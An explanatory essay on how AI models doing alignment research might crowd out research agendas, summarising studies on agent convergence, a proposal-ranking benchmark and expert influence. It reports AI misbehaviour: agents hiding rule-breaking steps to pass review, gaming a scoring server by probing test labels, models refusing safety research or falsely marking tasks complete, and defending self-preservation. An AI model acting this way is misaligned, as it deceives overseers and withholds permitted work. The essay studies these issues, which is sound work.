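# Keeping several alignment research agendas alive when one AI model does the research

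## Alignment agendas and automated researchers

Alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to act as the people who build and use them intend, including systems that may exceed human abilities. Most of it aims to prevent large harms. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from the AI company's alignment science team, gives mass loss of life and permanent loss of human control as examples. Experiments on today's models cannot show directly how a much more capable successor will behave, and researchers disagree about what would make such a system safe. They therefore pursue many lines of work that start from different premises.

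An alignment agenda is a line of research with its own assumptions about what makes AI systems safe and its own standard of progress. Laboratories and funders usually support several. Their portfolio is the set of agendas they support, with the share of compute, money and human attention each receives.

Until recently, people did nearly all of this research. In 2026, Anthropic published experiments in which copies of its Claude models proposed alignment methods, tested them and decided what to try next. An AI agent that does this with little human help is called an automated alignment researcher. If such agents come to do much of the work, a single model's tendencies could shape a mix of research agendas that used to reflect the judgement of many people who disagreed with one another. Somebody then has to decide how much of the automated effort each agenda should get.

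### Four agendas

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. They consider good behaviour in tests weak evidence of safety, because a model may give harmless answers for bad reasons and behave differently in untested situations. They also assume that the network's internal activity has a structure people can decode. They produce descriptions of circuits (groups of components that together carry out a computation) and probes that detect a concept in the model's activity. They disagree about what counts as progress. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, distinguishes two groups. One wants to reverse-engineer a network and checks a proposed circuit by testing its causal effects. The other, "pragmatic" group asks whether a tool helps with a concrete safety problem, such as finding a hidden goal.

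Scalable oversight deals with a weakness in ordinary training, which relies on a signal that separates good outputs from bad. Call the available signal R and the correct one R\*. As Anthropic explains, a sufficiently capable model may learn to predict the difference between them, that is, the errors of its overseers, and training on R then rewards it for exploiting those errors. The agenda assumes that weaker supervisors can still steer a stronger system, with AI assistance or with training methods that generalise well from flawed lessons. It produces oversight procedures, such as debates between AI systems in front of a judge. Researchers often measure progress in small replicas of the problem, where they know the right answers and withhold them from the overseer. In weak-to-strong supervision, for example, a weak model stands in for the human and teaches a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated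 Alignment Researchers* (2026) scores the result by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model after weak teaching − weak teacher) / (strong model at its best − weak teacher)

PGR is 0 if the strong model learned to do only as well as its teacher, and 1 if the teacher's mistakes did not lower the strong model's performance at all.

Agent foundations is a theoretical agenda. Its researchers think that nobody yet understands agency, optimisation or abstraction well enough to say what aligning a superintelligence would mean, and that a good answer should hold for any mind, whatever it runs on. They produce definitions, theorems and impossibility results, and hope eventually to derive designs that stay safe when a system reflects on itself. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair describes it as an attempt to understand a real phenomenon by almost entirely mathematical or philosophical methods.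 Others can check the proofs, but experts have to argue about whether a theorem captures anything important about real agents, and sceptics object that without experiments the argument may never end.

In training against measured failures, researchers use benchmarks to measure a known fault, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), and train the model until its scores improve. This agenda assumes that the benchmarks capture the fault and that the improvement carries over to situations they do not cover. It produces training methods and data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) score a method on each benchmark by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closes. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method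 scores zero if it leaves any benchmark at or below its starting point. They exclude methods that significantly damage general ability, and use a further benchmark, which the researcher never sees, to test whether the gain generalises. Anthropic concedes that even its broader behavioural audits are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

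### How unevenly people are spread

Arb Research sorted the public technical work of the year to 30 November 2025 into about 70 agendas and estimated the full-time-equivalent staff for most of them. Some of its entries lie close to the four agendas above:

| Entry in the review | Nearest agenda | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models by optimising their outputs) | Training against measured failures | over 500 |
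| Reverse engineering | Interpretability | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Interpretability | 50–100 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Scalable oversight | 2–20 |
| Supervising AIs improving AIs | Scalable oversight | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents (keeping goals intact through self-modification) | Agent foundations | 1–10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda | Agent foundations | 3 |

These are rough guesses. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and say they are not specialists in almost all of the areas covered. One commenter found nonexistent paper titles in an entry. The same person can also appear under several headings, so adding the figures does not give a headcount. Still, errors of this kind cannot explain a gap as large as the one between 500 and three. Publications show a similar pattern. The review's *Theory* page has 65 papers across nine theoretical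 agendas, while sparse coding alone has 44 listed outputs. The method may explain part of that difference, since the reviewers admit that they mostly capture work on problems that people can already write papers about.

Commercial needs partly shape the human portfolio of alignment research, so it is not a neutral starting point. The teams that prepare commercial models for release do most of the iterative alignment work, and their companies would need much of it for their products even if nobody worried about catastrophe. The amount of this work is therefore weak evidence of how promising it is as a route to safe superintelligence.

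The boundaries between agendas are also a matter of judgement. The review's *Methodology* defines an agenda by "similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". A stricter test, requiring separate assumptions and a separate standard of progress, would merge a number of the 70 agendas. The reviewers tried to have an AI system redraw the categories from the papers, but found the results poor. A funder who wants to divide money by agenda must first decide where one agenda ends and another begins, and two sensible funders could decide differently.

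### How an automated run works

Anthropic's experiments published in April and August 2026 share a basic design. People choose the problem, the model to improve and the score, then start several copies of one model. In April, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 all worked on weak-to-strong supervision. In August, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten alignment failures. Each copy in the April experiment had its own sandbox, a closed-off workspace where it could write and run code. It also received a research direction, a short starting instruction pointing it to a particular approach. According to Anthropic, one copy's instruction recommended interpretability tools and another's suggested reweighting the training data.

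A research direction is much narrower than an agenda, so nine agents with nine directions can try very different techniques and still all be working on the same agenda. The April agent with the interpretability tools, for example, was still doing scalable oversight, because its success was measured by PGR.

Chen and colleagues describe the August loop in most detail. Four "librarian" agents first survey the literature and write a shared summary. Each of the five researcher agents reads the summary and the leaderboard, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its first choice as a short paper before it has any results. A monitor then reads the code and blocks the method if it uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor compares the paper with the code. If both approve, the agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200,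 a data-centre processor, and sends the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agent cannot access the hidden test data.

The score appears on a leaderboard, and the result appears on a shared forum with a snapshot of the code so that other agents can extend it. The agent starts its next attempt in a fresh session, with a memory file that records what it has already tried. It continues until its scores stop rising, for up to 48 hours. Repeatedly changing a method to raise a score in this way is called hill-climbing.

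The channel between the copies can be very limited. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception among AI agents, rebuilt a simplified version of the April environment, this time with two agents in a shared workspace. The agents never talk directly. Their forum is a folder of files that each agent has to open for itself, and a separate tool displays earlier runs and baselines. An agent can put an observation without a score in the folder, but a ranking can't include it.

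People still have to check what automated researchers produce. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had hidden a rule-breaking step so that their method would pass review. In April, one agent working on mathematics problems bypassed the weak teacher and instructed the strong model to pick the most common answer.

Laboratories probably use copies of a single model for practical reasons. A laboratory has its own best model at hand, pays no outside supplier for it, and may have a version stronger than anything on sale. It can also keep confidential code and unreleased weights inside the company. Engineers have to fit prompts, tools and monitors to a model, and they must repeat some of that work for each additional one. These are good engineering reasons, but they have nothing to do with which agendas deserve support. The same model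 can also end up in several roles. In August, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, served as the monitor that approved the code, and drew up the categories that the study used to measure how varied the proposals were.

### What there is to divide

A laboratory that runs automated researchers must divide three resources among agendas: model usage (the agents' running time), compute for their experiments, and the attention of human researchers, who choose problems, build the measures and check the results.

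Model usage costs much less than human researchers. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. At those rates, running five agents for the full 48 hours costs about $960, about the same as six and a half hours of a researcher's time. Experiments add to the cost. The April study cost about $18,000 in model usage and training for 800 hours of agent work, or about $22 an hour, which is still far below the rate for a human researcher.

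Human attention is harder to buy. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the April study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, says that alignment has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them, and presents automation as a remedy. Automation relieves the shortage of people to propose ideas and run experiments, but it may well worsen the shortage of people to check them. Anthropic suggests that the main bottleneck could move from generating ideas to evaluating them. The August agents had to write their short papers because they produced far more methods than anyone could inspect by rerunning them.

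Alignment agendas need processor time and expert judgment in different proportions. Training against measured failures uses processor time at every step. Agent foundations needs hardly any, but it does need hours from the few people who can tell a useful definition from an empty one. Giving every agenda the same number of processor-hours would therefore do almost nothing for agent foundations.

### Crowding out and justified reallocation

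Crowding out happens when an agenda loses resources for reasons unrelated to its promise. An agenda's promise is the contribution that additional resources would likely make to AI safety, given what other people are already doing. Losing resources because the evidence about that promise has changed is justified reallocation. The two can look identical in a budget, so telling them apart requires knowing why the resources were moved.

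A laboratory that stops funding a theoretical agenda because its central conjecture turned out to be false is reallocating resources. If the agenda shrinks because the laboratory's model seldom suggests it, or because its results do not fit on a leaderboard, it is being crowded out. The distinction is less obvious when agents make one agenda much more productive. An extra dollar spent there may then buy more safety than before, which would make it reasonable to move money towards that agenda, but this justification is only as strong as the evidence that the extra output improves safety as well as the score.

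An agenda's share of compute can fall even when the amount it receives doesn't. If a laboratory doubles its compute and gives all of the increase to one agenda, every other agenda's share halves, but each has as much compute as before. Reviewers' time can't be expanded in the same way. If one agenda suddenly produces hundreds of results that need checking, reviewers have less time for the others, which may therefore lose review time before they lose any compute.

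In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which provides a real case for testing the definition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches a concept people recognise. The team's progress update, by Lewis Smith and colleagues, is listed by Arb Research as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. It reports disappointing results on downstream tasks, the practical jobs that the features are supposed to help with. On its face, cutting back after those results is justified reallocation.

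However, usefulness on practical jobs is the pragmatic camp's standard of progress. Someone who values sparse autoencoders as a step towards a full account of how networks compute could accept all the negative results and still think the cut premature. Anyone who calls the decision justified has to hold either that the tests also bear on that longer-term aim or that the aim deserves less support. The definition helps identify this disagreement but does not settle it.

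The cut was also limited in scope. DeepMind kept working on interpretability and changed only the mix of methods within that agenda. It was also one team's decision. Arb Research's review of that year still estimated that 50 to 100 people were working on sparse coding, enough to continue the work and perhaps prove DeepMind wrong. If copies of one model had been running most of the field's experiments, nearly the whole field could have turned away from the method at once.

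DeepMind's cut to its sparse autoencoder research would have been crowding out if automated researchers had simply stopped proposing the method and the work had dwindled without anyone testing it. Even if later tests had shown the method to be poor, the laboratory would have been right only by luck. Outsiders could dispute the negative results that DeepMind's team published, but when a model leaves an approach out of its proposals, there may be no stated reason to dispute.

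## What it means for a model to prefer an agenda

"This model prefers interpretability" could refer to three behaviours, which a laboratory needs to watch if it wants to notice crowding out. The model may propose interpretability projects more often than others when nobody tells it what to work on. It may rank an interpretability proposal above an equally good one from another agenda. Or it may carry out assigned interpretability tasks while refusing tasks from other agendas or leaving them unfinished. People can count all three behaviours without making a claim about what the model wants.

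Proposing can be measured as the share of a model's free proposals that belong to an agenda. Ranking can be measured as how often the model picks that agenda's proposal from a pair of equal quality, and willingness as the share of assigned tasks that it attempts in full. "Free" is an idealisation, because the wording of the request and the papers an agent normally reads first can both influence what it proposes.

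### How proposing, ranking and willingness come apart

Suppose a laboratory asks its model for 20 alignment projects and gets 18 that train against a benchmark, two on interpretability and none on agent foundations. It then shows the model two proposals, one for another benchmark project and one for a theorem about self-modifying agents. The model ranks the theorem higher and gives sensible reasons. When assigned the theorem, it works on the proof for two days. The model's own proposals suggest that it neglects agent foundations, but its ranking suggests the opposite. Conversely, a model might list self-preservation in AI systems among the most urgent problems and then refuse to write training data that reduces it.

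The blog post *The Quiet Bundling* describes a real mismatch of this kind in coding agents. Researchers gave Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 25 snippets of Python with random labels naming Claude, Codex, a human or nobody as the author. They found no meaningful evidence that the agents graded their own company's code higher. But when the agents had to write code that calls an AI service, they overwhelmingly chose their own vendor's software kit. The two tests measured different things, and familiarity with the kit may explain the choice. Still, someone who ran only the grading test would have concluded that the agents were impartial.

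Each habit harms an agenda at a different stage. A lean in proposing removes the agenda before anyone considers it, so nobody has to justify rejecting it. A lean in ranking affects proposals that already exist, including those that people wrote, but it leaves scores that a second judge can review. Low willingness harms an agenda after it is funded. An open refusal is easy to see, but if the model merely returns superficial work, the agenda yields few results per dollar, and a funder who looks at those results may cut it in good faith. That case is probably the hardest to catch, because the crowding out looks exactly like justified reallocation.

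When one model proposes, selects and completes the projects, modest preferences at each step compound. In an invented example, two agendas deserve equal effort, but the model makes 40 proposals for agenda A and 60 for agenda B. It then selects half of A's proposals and two thirds of B's, which leaves 20 for A and 40 for B. It completes 16 of A's 20 projects and all 40 of B's. Agenda A ends up with 16 of the 56 finished projects, or 29%, although no single step looks alarming.

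### Ranking: the TASTE benchmark

A model that ranks an agenda low because the agenda has little to offer is not crowding it out. Whether a low ranking crowds out an agenda therefore depends on how well the model's rankings match the agendas' actual promise. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tries to measure something close to this by testing whether a model can tell which of two safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred.

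Full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written 93 proposals for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Automated filters and an AI agent, with some human feedback, cut each set of 80 to three. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the resulting 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of the ten scored each set of three, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

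Choosing among proposals is a fuzzy task, with no clear evaluation criteria and systematic flaws in human judgement. Before the discussions, raters agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the clearest cases, in which one rater reported strong confidence after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how many pairs each proposal could appear in. These rules left 92 pairs. To estimate human performance, they compared each label with the scores of raters who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the label, and found 77% agreement. A stricter comparison, limited to raters who had scored both proposals, found 83% agreement but covered only 50 of the pairs.

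Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, with 60%. The others all scored within the range that chance would explain, the lowest at about 41%. Fable 5's score could also be due to chance. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, and the best of 19 judges whose choices were unrelated to the labels could easily score near 60%. Some evidence suggests Fable 5 was not just lucky, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved by as much when it scored proposals one at a time.

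General ability does not seem to help much. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did very well on tests of agents' practical skills but scored near chance.

### Bad judgement or a different view

A low score shows that a model disagrees with the raters, and the raters could be wrong. They came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and a single person set 38 of the 92 labels. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements between raters came from a misreading by one of them, but 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. Competent people can reasonably differ in the last two ways, so a model could in principle hold a defensible view that none of the ten raters shares.

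The models' errors suggest that their choices depended partly on how the proposals were presented. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and a considered view should not depend on which text comes first. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question printed above it, although they were instructed to concentrate on the idea itself. Fable 5 agreed with the label on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question improved models' results on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

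Perhaps neither the raters nor Fable 5 had time to form a considered view. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* objected that the raters had about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The published schedule, which allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals, supports the ten-minute figure. A model or a person with a day to read the literature might do much better.

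Most of the gap between models and experts looks like hasty and inconsistent judgement, with little sign of a rival theory of what alignment needs. But where a model disagrees with experts consistently and for stated reasons, the experts' labels cannot settle who is right. Someone would have to run both projects and compare the results.

For a portfolio, whether a judge's errors keep falling on the same agenda matters more than how accurate the judge is. A judge that marks down the same agenda each time could get the same score on TASTE as one that picks at random, but it can leave that agenda without funding. The random judge also wastes money, but it spreads the waste over every agenda, so none is crowded out.

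The benchmark also cannot show which agendas a model marks down. All 93 source proposals came from three areas of experimental work: scalable oversight, AI control (keeping a system safe even if it is trying to cause harm) and model organisms (models in which researchers deliberately create a fault to study it). None came from agent foundations. The raters had to imagine choosing projects for fellows who each had four months and $15,000 of computing a month, a criterion that suits experiments far better than proving theorems.

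### Refusals of safety research

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about willingness from four models given simulated work as research assistants inside an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research, while Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 refused far less often.

The two models gave several kinds of reasons for refusing. Sometimes they objected to the aim of the research, saying, for instance, that self-preservation is valid in certain circumstances, or that a model should be able to report wrongdoing when it thinks that is appropriate. Sometimes they objected to taking part in their own training, which they said needed proper human approval and oversight. In other cases they said the task was too broad and consequential because it would directly change production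 models or training data, and offered recommendations instead. These stated reasons may not be what caused the refusals.

Whether models refused a task depended more on its aim than on its method. They refused many more requests to change safety-relevant behaviour than requests to improve, for example, a model's mathematics. A laboratory that tracked only techniques could therefore miss the problem, because its model might write synthetic training data for one agenda but decline to write it for another that tries to make models easier to correct.

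These rates are weak evidence about safety research in general. Souly and colleagues chose several of the research aims because earlier versions of the models had reacted unusually to them, and all four models are older than the Claude Opus 4.8 agents that Anthropic used in its August experiment. Some refusals may even be desirable, since a laboratory might want its model to insist on human approval before it helps to retrain itself. A research manager should worry more that, when no user was present, the two Claude models often refused a task by marking it as complete without attempting it. In an automated run with thousands of results, these refusals could make an agenda look unproductive.

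### How a model's leanings spread through its users

A model can also affect a portfolio through the people who ask it for advice, even at a laboratory that would never let it set the allocation. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts follow an AI agent on questions with no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the results to a general audience.

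The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of what effect an intervention had. Each used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions they faced:

| Decision | Defensible options |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Yield per operating cost, or crop yield per hectare |
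| Comparison method | Adjusting for differences in levels, or comparing changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms covered | The full membership, or enrolled farms |
| Weighting | By production, or equally per farm |
| Recommendation | Discontinue the programme, or roll it out |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The participants did not know this. The agent had to argue honestly, and the German trade site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that it was also instructed to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

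Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the recommendation depended on the steps before it. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

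According to KIberblick, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. More than half of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

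The trial has obvious limits because the agent was told to take a side, everyone worked on the same synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. The instruction to take a side may matter less than it seems, though, since KIberblick reports a check in which an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The coin flips in the trial pushed people in different directions, but in ordinary use one model's default would push them all the same way, and they would find that they agreed. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the researchers' warning that such false consensus could make AI safety reviews less independent.

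Expertise does not always protect people from an agent's influence. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals thinking aloud as they did a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but they finished less. In the farming trial, 凤凰网 reports that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. The two results are compatible because scrutiny finds mistakes, and in the farming trial both options were defensible, so there was no mistake to find. Choosing an agenda is more like the farming decisions than the hiring test.

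User satisfaction is no better as a warning sign. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers had a hidden aim to promote a worse option. In financial decisions, 86.8% of participants who used one such adviser called it helpful, compared with 97.5% of those who used a neutral one.

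Telling people not to consult the model would also deprive them of useful help. 凤凰网 reports that in the farming task, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that AI reduced the median time from 90 minutes to 65. A funder who understands research but is new to alignment is fairly similar to the trial's participants, and could both produce a better analysis with the model and adopt its opinion. A researcher who has spent ten years on one agenda probably has firmer views, and the trial included nobody in that position.

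This kind of influence would also undermine the obvious check on a model's rankings, which is to compare them with expert ratings. If the experts consulted the model before scoring proposals, their ratings would move closer to its rankings even if its judgement had not improved.

### No direct test across agendas

No one appears to have directly tested which alignment agendas models favour, though the evidence for this is thin. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists no such test among its posts up to July 2026, but other groups publish elsewhere. Experiments on automated researchers record which methods agents propose when they can choose freely, but only within a single problem. The closest work on the blog is an October 2025 project that put more than 300,000 questions about conflicting values to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Each model showed its own pattern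 of priorities. Models from different developers might therefore also favour different agendas, but the project tested choices between values, not research programmes.

Testing whether a model's rankings favor one agenda would require pairs of equally good proposals from different agendas, but each agenda has its own standard of quality. Specialists could address this by rating the proposals within their own field. If a model regularly ranks benchmark projects that benchmark researchers consider weak above the ideas theorists consider their best, and never ranks weak theory above the best benchmark projects, it may favor benchmark work, and the pattern is worth investigating. The pattern would not prove bias, because someone could argue that even weak work in one agenda is worth more than strong work in the other.

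A model's preference is harder to judge from the research it proposes, because even the mix of agendas that human researchers pursue is not a neutral baseline. Researchers could instead give several models the same literature and the same open request, then compare the mixes of agendas they propose. If half of one model's proposals are about interpretability and only a tenth of another's are, then at least one of the models is influenced by something other than how promising the agendas are.

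## Whether copies of one model converge on the same methods

Copies of one model have the same weights, so without direction they may all try the same thing. Two Anthropic studies tested this within single problems. Both found that the copies converge on similar methods, but the studies' results differ on whether giving each copy a different starting point helps.

### The April study of weak-to-strong supervision

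Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a model with half a billion parameters, as the weak teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, which is eight times larger, as the strong student. In the main task, the student picked the better of two chatbot replies. The agents had the teacher's unreliable labels but not the correct ones. They could combine those labels with the student's existing knowledge, then send the student's answers to a remote server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR). A PGR of 0 means the student performed at the teacher's level, and 1 means it performed at its own best.

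Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on this task, and their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The 0.97 probably overstates how well the agents did. The server accepted unlimited submissions, so they could learn from the test itself. In an extreme case, an agent trained the student with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also changed their answers to the few examples they were least sure of, one at a time, and inferred the correct label from the change in score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

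Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on fresh data from a mathematics task and a coding task. They could adjust settings but not the methods. The highest-scoring method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of comparisons between helpful replies. The method had scored 0.78 in the agents' environment, but in production it improved results by half a point, which is within the noise. It estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong by checking them against the larger model's own preferences, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences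 poorly, since they asked the model to answer A or B without reasoning first. They report no production trial of the method that scored 0.97.

### Measuring variety with entropy

The most relevant comparison for a portfolio was between a team of nine agents that each received their own research direction and a team of nine that received none. The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher PGR. The agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which the student model learns from its own predictions.

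To track this, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families: self-training, ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curriculum, model internals, evolutionary methods and "other". They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the team, a number that summarises how evenly its agents are spread over the families at a given moment:

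H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₁₁ log₂ p₁₁)

Here p₁ is the share of agents working in the first family, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. A family with no agents adds nothing. The result is in bits.

Suppose nine agents work in nine different families. Each family's share is 1/9, and H is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, the maximum for nine agents. If seven agents work in one family and the other two each work in their own, the big family contributes 0.28 bits and each small one 0.35, so H falls to 0.99. If all nine work in the same family, H is 0. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the equivalent number of equally popular families, which is nine in the first case and about two in the second.

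If nine agents each picked one of the eleven families at random, a few would pick the same one by chance, and the entropy of their choices would average about 2.5 bits. Only entropy well below that suggests a shared tendency.

The measure also depends on how methods are grouped into families. Two agents trying slightly different kinds of distillation count as identical, while two agents in similar families count as just as different as two whose methods have nothing in common. A finer list of families would raise every value, so comparing teams sorted with the same list is safer than relying on any single value.

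Agents given research directions kept exploring different methods throughout the run. Many of the directions that worked were ones Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. They describe five successful methods, which scored from 0.62 to 0.93 and have little in common. One trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. Another keeps only the examples whose labels fit the way the student internally groups similar texts. A third looks for a direction in the student's internal activity that tracks truth, then adjusts the weights by trial and error to make the student's answers consistent. A laboratory with five such methods has alternatives when the best one fails in production, unlike a team that has spent 800 hours refining only self-training.

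However, the comparison rests on one team of each kind. The researchers calculated confidence bands for the entropy by resampling individual agents. But agents on a team read each other's findings and copy each other's code, so nine of them are closer to one observation than to nine. The bands therefore don't measure how different a second pair of teams would have been.

### The August study: one dominant method per problem

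Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 proposed methods in the August study of ten alignment failures. The proposals for most failures were very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one.

The dominant method differed from one failure to the next, which is evidence against the model having a favourite technique that it applies everywhere. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature on each failure. Their setup would have strengthened any influence the literature had. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the earlier version of their paper, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a shared literature survey written by copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each entry was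 a recipe, with ordered steps and the settings needed to reproduce the method. The agents' briefing added a one-line hint on how to improve each benchmark. Five human newcomers with the same recipes and hints might well have made similar choices.

Limits on computing also narrowed the range of methods. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, was rare among the 1,601 methods because each attempt got so little processor time. A reader who didn't know this could wrongly attribute its rarity to a bias in the model against reinforcement learning.

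On jailbreaks and on concealed uncertainty (answering confidently without signalling doubt), the agents began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They switched to preference optimisation around the middle of the run, once it scored better.

On sycophancy there is even some evidence that they converged on the right thing. Chen and colleagues repeated that search with parts of the toolbox forbidden, and compared the best method each search found by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed:

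| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Self-distillation here means training the model to stay close to the output of a frozen copy of itself. When the agents could use it, 84% of their valid methods did. On this score, most of the agents had moved to something that works better. But each row is a single run, and all three restricted searches also ruled out preference optimisation, so the results don't show whether an approach the agents neglected would have done as well.

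Human researchers converge too. For deception, the best idea submitted by a person and the best method found by the agents both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. Neither study measured how much a group of human researchers would have varied on the same problem, so we can't say whether the copies are more alike than people would be.

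### Whether variety helped the score

Chen and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the agents' exploration did not correlate with their performance. Averaged over the ten failures, entropy stayed at about half its maximum, drifting down slightly, while the score kept rising.

This comparison is weak evidence that variety is useless, because its score is the best result so far, which can never fall. The score would climb while variety stayed flat even if variety mattered a great deal. In the same data, the score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run, and Chen and colleagues describe the exploratory phase as the productive one. That does not settle whether variety matters either, since almost any search makes its easiest gains first.

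In most of the ten runs, the agents converged on a single mechanism partway through, but on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) they kept exploring to the end. Chen and colleagues reported final scores of 57%, 40% and 96% for those three in the earlier version, and between 26% and 82% for the other seven. These scores show no obvious link between continued exploration and performance. However, each failure has its own benchmarks and target model, so a low score may just mean a hard problem.

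A better test would compare teams that work on the same problem and differ only in variety. The experiments with human ideas come closest to this.

### Starting from human ideas

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. The researchers submitted 30 training methods for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each method. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

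In 30 new runs, each team of agents started from one of these human ideas, with instructions to implement it faithfully, improve it, and drop it only if another idea clearly did better after a fair try. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting points. The agents usually outperformed the best human idea within a working day anyway, so a head start from one of these ideas could not have helped much. Agents in both sets of runs read the same literature survey, so the experiment tested whether it matters who chose the starting point, and provides little evidence about whether human knowledge helps.

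Another experiment varied the human ideas given to teams of five agents working on jailbreaks. Seven teams received no idea, seven received one idea shared by all five agents, and seven received a different idea for each agent. The three groups scored about the same, with the unguided teams slightly ahead.

The five ideas made so little difference because the variety they added soon disappeared. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and calculated entropy over every eleven consecutive proposals. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one. The gap closed within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of ten proposals from one family and one from another.

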